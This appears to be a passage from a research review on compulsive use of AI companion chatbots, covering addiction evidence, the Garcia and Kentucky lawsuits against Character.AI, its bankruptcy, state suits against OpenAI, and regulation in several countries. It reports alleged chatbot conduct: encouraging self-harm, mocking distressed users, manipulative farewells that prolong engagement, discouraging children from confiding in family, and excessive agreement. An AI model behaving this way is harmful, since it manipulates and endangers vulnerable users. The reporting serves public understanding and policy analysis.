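Víctor Ciudad-Fernández and two colleagues argued in 2025 that "ChatGPT addiction" is a doubtful idea, because there was too little evidence that people suffered serious consequences or became unable to function. *The AI Genie Phenomenon* contains evidence against this view, including accounts of failed attempts to quit and neglected responsibilities. One user reinstalled the app every time they deleted it and said that doing anything else made their chest hurt.

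The Reddit accounts show that some people need help, but not that they share a distinct disorder. The researchers searched for the word "addiction" and sorted the results by a standard list of addiction symptoms, so a close match was likely. Users opened more chats or used chatbots for more purposes, but the researchers did not find tolerance in the usual sense of needing more and more time. They suggest widening the definition to include what they found. They may be right, but if the definition is widened whenever a symptom is missing, the claim that users are addicted becomes very hard to disprove.

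Questionnaires have a different problem, which is that people who say they feel dependent on AI may still disagree with the items meant to measure dependence. Researchers have built several scales for AI dependence by adapting ideas from drug, social media and other addictions. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, gave items from such scales to 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. They recruited them through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and a newsletter for interns. About a quarter (74) said they felt dependent on AI, yet their typical answers to most of the dependence items were on the "disagree" side.

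Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales do not measure what young adults mean by dependence. Their participants described turning to ChatGPT before thinking, letting it make decisions and feeling their own skills fade. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for reasons related to companionship. It is equally plausible that the low scores were accurate because people who rely on ChatGPT for essays are dependent in the everyday sense but not addicted. Participants who described themselves as dependent differed from the others in how often they used chatbots, but not in how long their sessions lasted.

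Critics also worry that the addiction label treats ordinary attachment as an illness. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, active Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, and almost as much as a pet. An addiction checklist could count that distress as withdrawal. But grief for a pet isn't considered a sign of addiction, and someone can love an AI companion without losing control of how much they use it.

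The American Psychiatric Association's proposed criteria for internet gaming disorder set a stricter test, requiring at least five of nine symptoms within a year. A single Reddit post can't show how long a problem has lasted or whether a clinician would agree with the writer. Repeated interviews over a year with people who seek treatment would be much better evidence. For now, "compulsive use" seems the safer term, because it describes what people report without implying that they all have the same disorder.

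### Who seems most at risk

Lonely people are the group that comes up most often in these studies. Loneliness appeared in 23 of the 86 entries about pseudosocial companions, and the 18 users whom Yuan and colleagues interviewed reported moderate loneliness on average. Loneliness could be both a cause and an effect of compulsive use. Research cited in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* found that companions relieved loneliness each day for a week, but the relief didn't build up. A lonely person would then have a good reason to return every night but wouldn't become less lonely over time. No study described here has followed people closely enough to confirm that cycle.

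Surveys also link problematic chatbot use to depression, social anxiety, low self-esteem and anxiety about being abandoned. Such use could contribute to these problems or result from them. Some of the surveys studied general chatbots, so the links may not apply equally to companions.

The evidence that young people are more prone to compulsive use is weaker than its prominence in public debate suggests. Young people use AI for companionship more often. In the British sample, the odds fell by about 2% with each year of age, which gives a 20-year-old roughly twice the odds of a 60-year-old. But this doesn't show that young users have more trouble stopping. Chen and Hiniker recruited only young adults, as did Milton and colleagues, so neither study can show that older users cope better. A teenager may still have more to lose from the same habit, because it can displace schooling and first relationships.

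Compulsive daydreamers may be a smaller group at particular risk. In 22 of the role-play entries, users described a problem with daydreaming, and some said it began before they tried a chatbot and had become far worse since. For them, the chatbot is unlikely to have caused the original problem. These are users' own accounts on Reddit, however, and they may have diagnosed themselves.

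## Deaths, lawsuits and regulators' cases

By 25 October 2026, no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a list that an app maker compiled from court dockets and the websites of attorneys general. Most of the evidence in these cases therefore consists of allegations.

### What Megan Garcia alleged

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024, about ten months after he started using Character.AI. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had rehired both men. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) summarises her account. Judge Anne Conway wrote the order after the defendants asked her to dismiss the case, and at that stage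 a judge must treat the plaintiff's factual claims as true.

According to Garcia, her son talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*. One exchanged declarations of love with him and asked him to ignore romantic interest from other women. Another took part in sexual exchanges with him, and a third presented itself as a licensed therapist. At the time, the app was rated suitable for children aged 12 and over.

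Garcia alleged that her son became addicted within a couple of months. He wrote in a journal that he couldn't go a day without one of the characters and that being apart from it made him very depressed. He spent more time alone, left a school basketball team and began paying $9.99 a month for the premium version. If this account is accurate, he showed at least two of the usual signs of behavioural addiction, withdrawal and conflict.

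His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist didn't know about Character.AI and thought social media was the cause. Five days before he died, his parents took away his phone, but he found it and messaged the character again. Garcia's case treats its last reply as encouragement, although neither side of that exchange mentioned death. Suicide rarely has a single cause. (People in the United States who are thinking about it can call or text 988 at any hour.)

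### What the judge decided

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech, and that the law on defective products doesn't apply to Character.AI because it is a service.

Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' right to receive information, but wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that its characters' output was speech. The company had compared the characters to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects. Conway wanted it to explain how they were alike, especially how words assembled by a language model express an idea. She drew on a Supreme Court opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a company that leaves a decision to an AI tool has made an expressive choice.

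Free-speech advocates criticized the ruling. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the analysis cursory, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that the judge was wrong. Their objection is reasonable, because a chat with an invented queen closely resembles interactive fiction, and people trained the model and wrote the character. But Conway left open whether chatbots' words are protected, and the company could have returned with a fuller argument. In June 2025 it asked to appeal immediately, according to MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights* (2025), but the case settled without a higher court deciding the issue.

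Conway allowed Garcia to bring product liability claims over Character.AI's design choices, but not over ideas its characters expressed. The ruling followed the reasoning of an earlier Florida case, in which a man hit by a Lyft driver sued over the design of Lyft's app and the court treated the app as a product. The design choices Garcia complained of included failing to confirm users' ages, giving users no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and programming characters with human mannerisms such as stuttering.

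Conway also found that the company owed users a duty of care, because it had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control that risk. She let nearly all of Garcia's other claims continue, including one that Google had knowingly assisted the company by supplying specialised computing.

Conway dismissed only one claim on its merits, which was for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida usually requires offensive physical contact for such a claim, and the conduct had been directed at the son rather than the mother. She cited a precedent in which obscene comments and sexual invitations were not enough. An adult whose AI companion insults or propositions them might therefore struggle to sue in Florida for the distress alone.

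Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia in January 2026, so no jury heard the evidence. Other families had sued by then, including three in September 2025, according to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. Moen reports that the courts dismissed the settled Character.AI cases in October 2026. A settlement is not an admission or a ruling, so these settlements did not establish whether the app had caused any of the harm.

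### The argument that addictive design is a defect

Lawyers who think an app is addictive have to sue under product liability law. They argue that the app is a product, that the company chose a design that made it unreasonably dangerous, and that this design injured someone. If a court applies strict liability, they don't have to prove that the company was careless. They do have to prove it for a negligence claim, which is why the lawyers focus on what executives knew. Pointing to a safer design the company could have used also helps their case.

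Compulsive use can be the injury itself, for example if a teenager stops sleeping and fails at school. It can also lead to another injury, because someone who can't put an app down sees more of its harmful replies. Garcia relied mainly on the second argument. She also alleged that Character.AI used her son's data to hold his attention so that it could collect more data for its models. Chai has published a roughly similar method, but no court tested whether Character.AI did the same.

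In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman treats Garcia's case as one of many online addiction suits and warns that early wins may give plaintiffs "false hope". Calling it an addiction suit makes the ruling sound broader than it was. Of the design choices Judge Conway listed, only the human mannerisms plausibly keep people talking. She did not discuss streaks, notifications or pleas to stay, or decide that addictiveness is a defect.

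The experiments with scripted goodbyes could help a plaintiff, because a neutral farewell is an obvious, safer alternative to a manipulative one. The plaintiff would still need evidence that manipulative farewells, repeated over months, had damaged a particular person's life, since being kept in a chat for an extra minute and a half isn't an injury.

Conway's distinction works well for age checks and reporting tools, which don't depend on anything a character says. It works much less well for a companion's personality, where the design and the expression are often the same thing. A plaintiff would call a clingy goodbye a feature that the company built to keep users in the app, while the company would call it a line of dialogue.

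The approach has worked against social media companies, with verdicts totaling $375 million, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). The firm representing Kentucky against Character.AI had a leading role in the social media and opioid litigation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

### How companies defend themselves

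Free speech is the broadest defence, because it could end a case before anyone examines the evidence. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, Character.AI argued in its motion to dismiss that courts have consistently rejected suits over harmful speech in media, even when a child died. Its lawyers also warned of a "chilling effect" on the AI industry, according to the Free Speech Center.

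A company can also argue that the user was already unwell. Setzer's therapist diagnosed him after he had been using the app for some time, so the diagnosis fits both this argument and Garcia's account. Evidence from before April 2023 would be more useful. Prior vulnerability isn't a complete answer, since a company that expects lonely or depressed customers can be expected to design for them.

Companies can argue user choice more strongly against adult plaintiffs, who may have picked a menacing character, accepted the terms and paid for more. Garcia could disown any contract her son had made, because he was a minor. An adult would probably have to argue that compulsion had weakened their choice. That argument depends on whether heavy companion use is an addiction, which remains unsettled.

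Causation is probably the hardest thing to prove. Suppose an app has 20 million users and one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year. About 2,000 users would die by suicide each year even if the app had no effect on anyone. A family therefore has to connect particular design choices to the death, not just show that the person used the app. Conway accepted that the alleged defects had made the harmful conversations possible, but whether those conversations caused the death was a question for a trial.

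### Kentucky's suit

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies and its founders on 8 January 2026. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) calls the app "defective and unreasonably dangerous" and alleges that the company designed characters to entice children while putting engagement ahead of their wellbeing. Coleman at first blacked out many of the specific allegations, then filed an unredacted version on 7 October.

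*Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) describes several exchanges from 2025 in the new version. One chatbot allegedly ridiculed a user's appearance and recommended a dangerous way to lose weight. Another allegedly encouraged a user who was thinking about self-harm. In March 2025 a user emailed the company's help centre to report that a chatbot had mocked them for having a mental illness and told them to end their life.

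If the transcripts are genuine, they clearly show a chatbot abusing users who were in distress. Horwitz reports that the circumstances of the conversations are unclear, although the state alleges that at least some of the users were children. The exchange about weight could have come from an ordinary chat, a test, or one of the "meanspo" characters that some people with eating disorders seek out. A company would have reason to block the reply in all three cases.

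Of these examples, the email is the most relevant to what Character.AI knew, because it suggests that a user told the company directly about such abuse. It doesn't show who read the email or what they did about it.

The complaint's case against the founders relies heavily on public sources. In February 2022, Shazeer and De Freitas endorsed safety goals for LaMDA, a Google chatbot they had helped build. Kentucky alleges that they launched Character.AI that September without completing the safety work. The complaint also quotes Shazeer comparing the field to alchemy and saying he wanted to "launch as fast as we can".

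Part of the chronology in Kentucky's complaint is inconsistent. The complaint has the founders leaving Google after a public controversy in June 2022 over whether LaMDA was sentient, despite what they had learned from it. But it also says they founded their company in 2021, and Conway's order dates their departure to November 2021. The broader point still holds, because Garcia alleged that Google had already refused to release LaMDA in 2021 on safety grounds, and the controversy preceded Character.AI's launch. All of this is better evidence of haste than of any plan to make users dependent.

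Character.AI did not immediately respond to Horwitz's request for comment about the unredacted filing. When Kentucky first sued, the company promised to keep defending "our technology and our commitment to user safety", according to WKMS (2026). Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the behaviour but couldn't. This is weak evidence about how the chatbots behaved in 2025, because the company had since added tools for responding to users in crisis, and one reporter can try only a few conversations.

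### What a case file can show

The longest randomised trials of chatbots lasted about a month, while Garcia's file covers ten months and presents her son's chats alongside his journal, schooling and treatment. A reader of the complete history could check whether he withdrew from friends before or after the chats intensified. In a lawsuit, each side can also demand the other's internal documents. These might show whether a company tested a less clingy character and rejected it because people used the app less. Outside researchers have no way to find this out.

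Case files can also reveal harms too rare for an experiment to detect. If a chatbot seriously injured one user in 50,000, the British trial of 2,028 people would almost certainly have found no cases, but an app with 20 million users would have about 400. So although the trial found no average effect on emotional health, the claims in some of these lawsuits could still be entirely true.

Court cases can't show how common harm is. Families sue when something terrible has happened, and their lawyers quote the worst messages. Kentucky's examples come from a service with more than 20 million monthly users, and nobody has counted how many of them received similar replies. Some harm also never reaches court because the family may not know about the app, just as Setzer's therapist didn't.

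Much of the evidence also stays private. Kentucky's most specific allegations were blacked out for nine months, and Garcia's settlement ended her case before a trial could make more of the record public. Another parent, Doe (2025), told a US Senate committee that Character.AI was fighting to keep her family's lawsuit out of public view.

### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, five days after Kentucky's unredacted filing. The company's finances suggest a larger problem than the lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court application in which the company said it could not generate enough cash because of high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

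Figures in a declaration by the chief executive, Colin Adams, give some idea of the scale of the losses. 404 Media reported the declaration and Bot Mutiny summarised it.

| Item | Amount per month |
|---|---|
| Computing for AI, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Computing for AI, 2025 | $10 million |
| Computing for AI, January to August 2026 | about $7 million |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | about $2.5 million |
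| Highest revenue from subscriptions | $2.8 million |
| Highest revenue from all sources | $5.3 million |
| Loss as of August 2026 | $8–9 million |

The company's highest monthly revenue would not have covered an average month of computing in 2026, even after it switched to cheaper hardware and other developers' models. It would probably have been in financial trouble even if no one had sued it. The company said legal costs contributed, and lawsuits may also have discouraged investors or pushed it to restrict features that brought in money. The figures don't separate these effects.

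The bankruptcy also affects who can be held responsible. According to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company wants to sell its assets free of existing claims, as far as the law allows. People with claims against the old company would then normally have to seek payment from the sale proceeds, not from the new owner. On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the bidding for the app at over $32 million, and that Disney would buy a licence to some of its technology and certain legal claims for $20 million. A judge will consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

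Forty attorneys general have asked for protections in any sale of Character.AI. Several had begun investigating the company after Garcia sued and had found potential violations of consumer and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The attorneys general worried that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on minors. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that they reserved the right to object in their filing but have not yet objected.

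Adults' chat histories will move to the buyer with their accounts, but those of users under 18 will not. The announcement doesn't cover what will happen to the minors' histories. This matters for privacy and for any future lawsuit, in which a child's chat history could be the main evidence.

### State suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Most of the allegations concern dangerous advice and misleading claims about safety, but the states also allege that ChatGPT fostered unhealthy emotional dependence. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* (2026) reports that Arizona makes the strongest claims about design. The state alleges that OpenAI built ChatGPT to simulate compassion and encourage prolonged engagement, including among minors, and that the chatbot sometimes discouraged children from confiding in their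 families.

OpenAI points to its safeguards and says it keeps strengthening them. No court has ruled on these claims. The month-long experiment with ChatGPT gives some support to Arizona's claim about engagement, because an expressive voice made people use it more. However, participants who used that voice did not become more dependent than those who used text. Arizona would need stronger evidence from OpenAI's own records or from individual users.

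### Regulators' actions on Replika and other companions

Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the maker of Replika, €5 million in 2025. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) lists the grounds as inadequate age checks, an insufficient legal basis for processing users' data, and too little openness about how the company used it. The authority was enforcing privacy law, so the fine is not a finding that Replika was addictive or that it abused anyone.

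Four months before the fine, three organisations sent a 67-page complaint about Replika to the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. They alleged that Luka used fake testimonials, marketed the app deceptively and designed its sales prompts to exploit vulnerable users. The complaint is more relevant to compulsive use than the fine is, but it is only a request for the Commission to act. The fine, the complaint and the family settlements do not establish "concrete legal liability" for emotionally designed products, although Mills says they do.

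The Commission opened its own inquiry into companion chatbots and their effects on children in September 2025. Such an inquiry gathers information and doesn't accuse a company of breaking the law. It could still help researchers if the Commission obtains and publishes data on how companies measure engagement and test for harm.

State attorneys general have also begun to use the language of product safety outside court. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General, a coalition of them wrote to 13 companies, including Chai, Replika and Nomi, asking for safety testing, clear warnings and recall procedures. Recalling a companion could mean withdrawing a character that someone loves.

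### No cases about users abusing chatbots

The lawsuits brought by families and by Kentucky are about harm to users, and the Pennsylvania Department of State's case is about characters that claimed to be health professionals. None of the lawsuits or regulatory actions in this section concerns a user who abused a chatbot.

The lack of lawsuits over chatbots that accept abuse is unsurprising, because a chatbot can't sue and the user is unlikely to complain. The most plausible plaintiff would be a partner or relative who believed that an app had trained someone to be cruel to them. The plaintiff would have to prove that the abuse carried over from the chatbot, that it would not have happened anyway, and that the company should have foreseen it. Research hasn't established even that abuse carries over for companion users in general, so the lack of lawsuits is almost no evidence about whether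 these chatbots do harm by accepting abuse.

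## How the public, users and lawmakers have reacted

Campaigners have already made large companies change voice assistants that accepted abuse. That dispute began five years before the Replika headlines.

### The outcry over Siri and Alexa

In February 2017 a reporter for the business news site Quartz directed insults and sexual remarks at Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa, Microsoft's Cortana and Google Home, all of which spoke with women's voices. The assistants mostly evaded the remarks, and some replies were grateful or flirtatious. Siri answered one sexist insult with "I'd blush if I could", and Alexa thanked the reporter for the feedback. Siri said "stop" only after the reporter called it sexy eight times in a row. Repeating "You are a giraffe" never produced that reply, so Apple's writers had apparently planned for persistent harassment and set a high threshold for objecting to it.

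The reporter argued that such replies reinforce the idea that women in service jobs put up with harassment. Late that year, as the #MeToo movement spread, a petition asked Apple and Amazon to "reprogram their bots to push back against sexual harassment", and about 17,000 people eventually signed it. In 2019 UNESCO, the UN agency for education and culture, named a report on women's digital skills after Siri's reply. *I'd Blush If I Could* argued that eager-to-please female assistants spread the belief that women are subservient and tolerate poor treatment.

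By then both companies had changed their assistants. According to Quartz's *Apple and Amazon are under fire for Siri and Alexa's responses*, Amazon gave Alexa a "disengagement mode" in spring 2017, with replies such as "I'm not going to respond to that". The petition came months later, so it can't have prompted this change. The February article might have, although Amazon credited customer feedback.

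Apple rewrote Siri's answers in 2018, and the reply to the insult became "I won't respond to that", Thalen reported for the Daily Dot. Apple's motives seem to have been mixed. In internal documents that a contractor leaked to The Guardian, Apple also told staff to deflect questions about feminism and #MeToo. One guideline, quoted in Engadget's *Apple rewrote Siri to dodge questions about feminism and #MeToo* (2019), was that "in nearly all cases, Siri doesn't have a point of view". A company that wants its assistant to have no opinions will avoid rebuking users as well as flirting with them. Cercas Curry and Rieser found in *#MeToo Alexa* that commercial assistants mostly avoided answering harassment.

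Some critics wanted voice assistants to do more than avoid responding to abuse. In 2022 Unilever's beauty brand Lux released an add-on that made voice assistants answer insults with insults, according to Lima and Morisseau. Apple had stopped giving Siri a female voice by default in 2021. Lima and Morisseau suspect that such changes let technology companies improve their image without dealing with sexism among their own staff. They cite a 2023 survey in which 72% of women in technology jobs had experienced sexism at work.

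The campaign changed what the assistants said. Whether users became less abusive is unknown, because the companies keep their conversation logs private. The fix was also unusually easy, because Apple's staff wrote Siri's replies to insults by hand and could replace an embarrassing one. A companion's replies aren't scripted, so a company can't fix them by editing a few lines. That may be one reason the 2022 stories about Replika seem to have led to no comparable campaign.

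### What polls on companions have asked

Most people who answer polls about AI companions know little about them, so their answers are mostly reactions to the idea. In YouGov's *Younger consumers show more awareness of AI companions but comfort remains low*, only 2% of consumers said they were very familiar with AI companions, and 12% said they were somewhat familiar. Among those aged 18 to 34, 26% said they were very or somewhat familiar.

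The clearest polling question about adults comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, which surveyed just over 2,000 registered voters in February 2025. MacKenzie's *Voters Alarmed by AI Chatbots' Impacts, Polling Finds* reports that 61% said it was unacceptable for companies to offer chatbots designed to form "romantic or erotic relationships" with users, and 82% agreed that children under 16 should be barred from them. The first result is hard to interpret because the question combines "romantic" with "erotic", and someone might object to pornography but not to an affectionate companion.

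Later that year the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative-leaning research group, commissioned a YouGov poll of 2,000 Americans of voting age. *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin* reports that 90% wanted families to be able to sue an AI company if its products contributed to "suicide, sexual exploitation, psychosis, or addiction in their child". The same share wanted AI companies to be legally required to act in users' best interests, as doctors and lawyers are. About nine in ten would ban chatbots that have sexual conversations with minors.

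These questions mention serious harms but no drawbacks of preventing them, so they are hard to disagree with. Addiction is also listed alongside suicide, so we can't tell from the answers how many people would support a lawsuit over compulsive use alone. Almost everyone took a side, and only three of the 2,000 respondents gave no opinion on sexual chatbots. By comparison, 23% of respondents in Pew Research Center's *Nearly 6 in 10 Americans support a social media ban* (2026) were unsure about banning under-16s from social media, while 56% were in favour and 21% against.

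In a British poll, support for banning under-16s from social media depended on what else the law would require. Ipsos' *2 in 3 support social media ban for under-16s* (2026) surveyed 1,082 adults aged 18 to 75 in June 2026. Support for a ban enforced by age checks was 69%. It rose to 80% if the law would also keep under-18s away from "romantic" or role-play chatbots, and fell to 50% if everyone in the country had to upload an ID or credit card. The 80% figure is for both measures together, so it doesn't measure support for restricting chatbots alone.

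None of these results covers the abuse of chatbots by users, which made headlines in 2022, so the public's view of it is largely unknown.

### Campaigns by parents and women's groups

Bereaved parents have been the most visible campaigners. Senator Hawley's office reports in *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) that some were present on 30 April 2026 when the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act, a federal bill that would ban AI companions for minors. Their testimony is influential partly because each parent speaks about a particular child.

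The National Parents Union, an American advocacy group, campaigned against a child safety bill in the House called the KIDS Act, saying it would override stronger state protections and shield technology companies from legal claims. The group's *NPU POLL* (2026) reports a survey of 1,511 parents of state-school pupils, in which about eight in ten wanted Congress to pass meaningful protections for children. This result supports the group's general aim, but it is weaker evidence that parents oppose the KIDS Act, since a parent could want strong protections and think the bill provides them.

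Women's groups have come closest to campaigning about abusive role-play itself. In Britain, the End Violence Against Women coalition wants the communications regulator, Ofcom, to make its voluntary guidance on violence against women compulsory. McGlynn and colleagues endorse this and also propose a new offence of "dangerous deployment" for companies that release a harmful chatbot without taking all reasonable steps to prevent the harm. They want victims to be able to sue, and they call for an urgent review of whether the criminal law should restrict simulations of rape, incest and child sexual abuse.

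Most of these proposals target companies, but the review could lead to limits on what adults type in private. McGlynn and colleagues defend such limits by comparing abusive chats to extreme pornography, which is already illegal to possess in England and Wales. The comparison is strongest for material that sexualises children. For other fictional abuse, it relies more on the claim that the chats serve as rehearsal for real abuse, which research has not yet established.

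### When users protest

Companion users have mostly protested when companies took something away. When Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, users described companions that had turned cold overnight, and some called the change a lobotomy. Moderators of the main Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention services. In March the company restored the feature for people who had joined before February. The restriction may have helped other users, though, since complaints of sexual harassment by Replika fell afterward.

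Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. It limited them to two hours a day until then and apologised to them for removing a central feature. Teenagers posted farewells to their characters and complained that they were losing a comfort or a creative hobby. Some users welcomed the ban, which might have been a relief to a teenager who had repeatedly tried to quit. Nobody has published a count of how many felt each way.

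Surveys on social media suggest that young people often prefer narrower rules to bans. *Children's wellbeing online*, the UK government's consultation summary for young readers, reports that 29% of young people supported a complete social media ban for under-16s, while 48% would allow some platforms. Support for restricting addictive design was also strong. Participants at the government's youth events often raised worries about chatbots, so teenagers don't all share the anger of those who lost their chatbot characters.

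Users protested when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a general assistant that many people used as a companion, with GPT-5 in August 2025. They complained that the new model was colder. OpenAI restored GPT-4o to paying subscribers within days, then removed it from ChatGPT permanently in February 2026, despite a campaign under the hashtag #keep4o. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which is hundreds of thousands of people on a service with hundreds of millions of users. Many of them missed its warmth and readiness to agree, qualities that critics blamed for encouraging dependence.

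Adults who paid for Replika or ChatGPT regained what they had lost, at least for a while, but teenagers on Character.AI did not. Revenue could explain the difference, but so could the lawsuits and political pressure over children, which made it much riskier for Character.AI to reverse its decision.

### Why attachment creates opposition to restrictions

A restriction on AI companions immediately takes something from attached users, who know what they have lost, while the people it protects may never learn that they would have been harmed. Attached users therefore have more reason to organise, even if they are far outnumbered by people who support the rule in polls.

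Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) gives a rough idea of how many users are attached to AI. Rainie and Husser screened about 4,000 American adults who use the internet and found that 27% had used AI for at least one social or emotional purpose in the past six months. Of the 1,000 people in that group, 24% said they would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, and 40% said they would miss it a bit. Those who would miss it a lot make up about 6.5% of American adults online (0.27 × 0.24).

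The survey's definition of a companion user is very broad and includes anyone who uses a chatbot for amusement. Of this group, 66% used one for amusement and only 9% for romantic chat. Someone who would miss ChatGPT's advice about their boss might not care what happens to Replika. The share of people who would fight a restriction on companion apps is probably much smaller than 6.5%.

Attached users do not necessarily oppose every rule. In the same survey, 35% said their chatbot sometimes agreed with them too much, and 27% said it sometimes seemed to want to keep them talking. A fifth had asked an AI whether their use of AI was healthy. Some of these people might welcome a ban on companions manipulating users who try to say goodbye, yet still be furious if their own companion disappeared. Lawmakers would probably meet less resistance if they regulated such features instead of banning the product.

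### American laws

New York's companion law took effect in November 2025, and California's SB 243 followed in January 2026. Connecticut has also passed a law, SB 5. The table lists the main duties in the New York and California laws.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users that the companion is not human | At the start of a conversation and at least every three hours | If a reasonable person could be misled |
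| Signs of suicidal thoughts | The operator must have a plan for responding and refer users to crisis services | Similar duties, and the operator must publish its plan |
| Extra rules for known minors | None | A reminder at least every three hours to take a break, and measures against sexually explicit images |
| Enforcement | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | An injured person can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

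Neither law stops an adult from insulting a character or requires the character to object. Both leave streaks, rewards and clingy farewells largely unregulated. An early version of California's SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more engagement, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed a stricter bill on children's companions, saying it could amount to a complete ban for minors.

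Most people with a problem will not see the three-hour reminders. On OpenCharacter, only the top 1% of users spent three to four hours a day on the platform, and even they might not do so in one sitting. The 50-year-old with five virtual lovers, whose sleep and work suffered, spent two hours a day and would not have seen a reminder. Someone who already wants to stop may also need more than a reminder.

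There is little evidence yet of what these laws have achieved. California's law requires companies to start reporting to the state's suicide prevention office in July 2027, including how often they referred users to crisis services. The reports should show whether companies follow their plans, but they won't measure compulsive use, and a rise in referrals could mean either better detection or more people in distress.

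Congress has considered tougher measures. US Congress' *GUARD Act* (2025) would ban companions for minors and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves. The bill's full title begins "Guidelines for User Age-verification", and age checks would affect adults too, since an app can't identify children without checking everyone. Another bill, the CHAT Act, would require age checks and parental consent before children could use chatbots. The GUARD Act has committee approval but is not yet law. Meanwhile, state legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety by August 2026, according to Ambrose's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026).

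### Rules in Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to addressing manipulative design, though it doesn't protect the character from abuse by the user. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. A companion that used guilt to keep a depressed teenager awake every night might break these rules, but a single clingy goodbye almost certainly would not, because the harm has to be significant.

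The draft rules on human-like AI that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 go furthest on compulsive use. They would bar companies from making addiction or the replacement of human contact a design goal. Companies would also have to watch for signs of dependence, remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and let them leave easily when they ask. The last requirement would cover the manipulative farewells that researchers found on PolyBuzz and Talkie. The draft is also unusually direct about abuse by the character. It would forbid chatbots to harm users' dignity or mental health through verbal abuse or emotional manipulation.

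These protections reduce users' privacy, because a company has to monitor people's most private conversations to detect dependence. The same draft also forbids content that endangers national security or spreads rumours, so a user in China might reasonably worry more about the monitoring than about an affectionate chatbot.

### Britain's unfinished rules

Parliament wrote Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 mainly for services where people share content with each other. The Act covers sites that let users publish characters for others to use, but a service that offers only private conversations with a chatbot can fall outside it.

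In June 2026 the UK government announced plans to keep under-18s off chatbots that mainly offer sexualised content. Its *Growing up in the online world* (2026) adds that other chatbots will not be able to offer children features for sexual role-play. Critics object that the plan misses general companion apps, which can encourage dependence without being mainly sexual, according to the law firm CMS's commentary *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026). Users can also create their own intimate characters on those apps.

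Britain already has stricter guidance on dependence, but only for schools. Under Department for Education standards described by CMS, developers of classroom AI should not imply that it has emotions, cultivate personal relationships with pupils or design conversations to prolong use. They should also avoid phrases such as "No one else will understand". A companion app could hardly follow these standards and still offer companionship, which may help explain why ministers haven't applied them more widely.

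Most recently, on 8 December 2026, the government opened a seven-week consultation on bringing more chatbots under the Act. The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) reports that the proposals would let Ofcom enforce rules on illegal content across chatbots, image generators and coding tools. Two weeks earlier, Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reported that children and adults were turning to chatbots for companionship.

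The UK government's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) likewise describes the aim of the change as protecting people from illegal content. Most insults to a fictional girlfriend are legal, and so is a character's plea for the user to stay. The change could still affect role-play about child sexual abuse or rape, if prosecutors and courts accept McGlynn and colleagues' view that obscenity law already covers some of it.

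### Objections and replies

Many adults object that the government should not supervise their fantasies or friendships. The laws in New York and California mostly avoid this objection because they let adults say what they like and require only reminders and help in a crisis. The objection is stronger against proposals to restrict role-play between an adult and a machine. Supporters can reply that society already restricts some material that adults use alone, but they need better evidence of harm before extending that principle to fiction in general.

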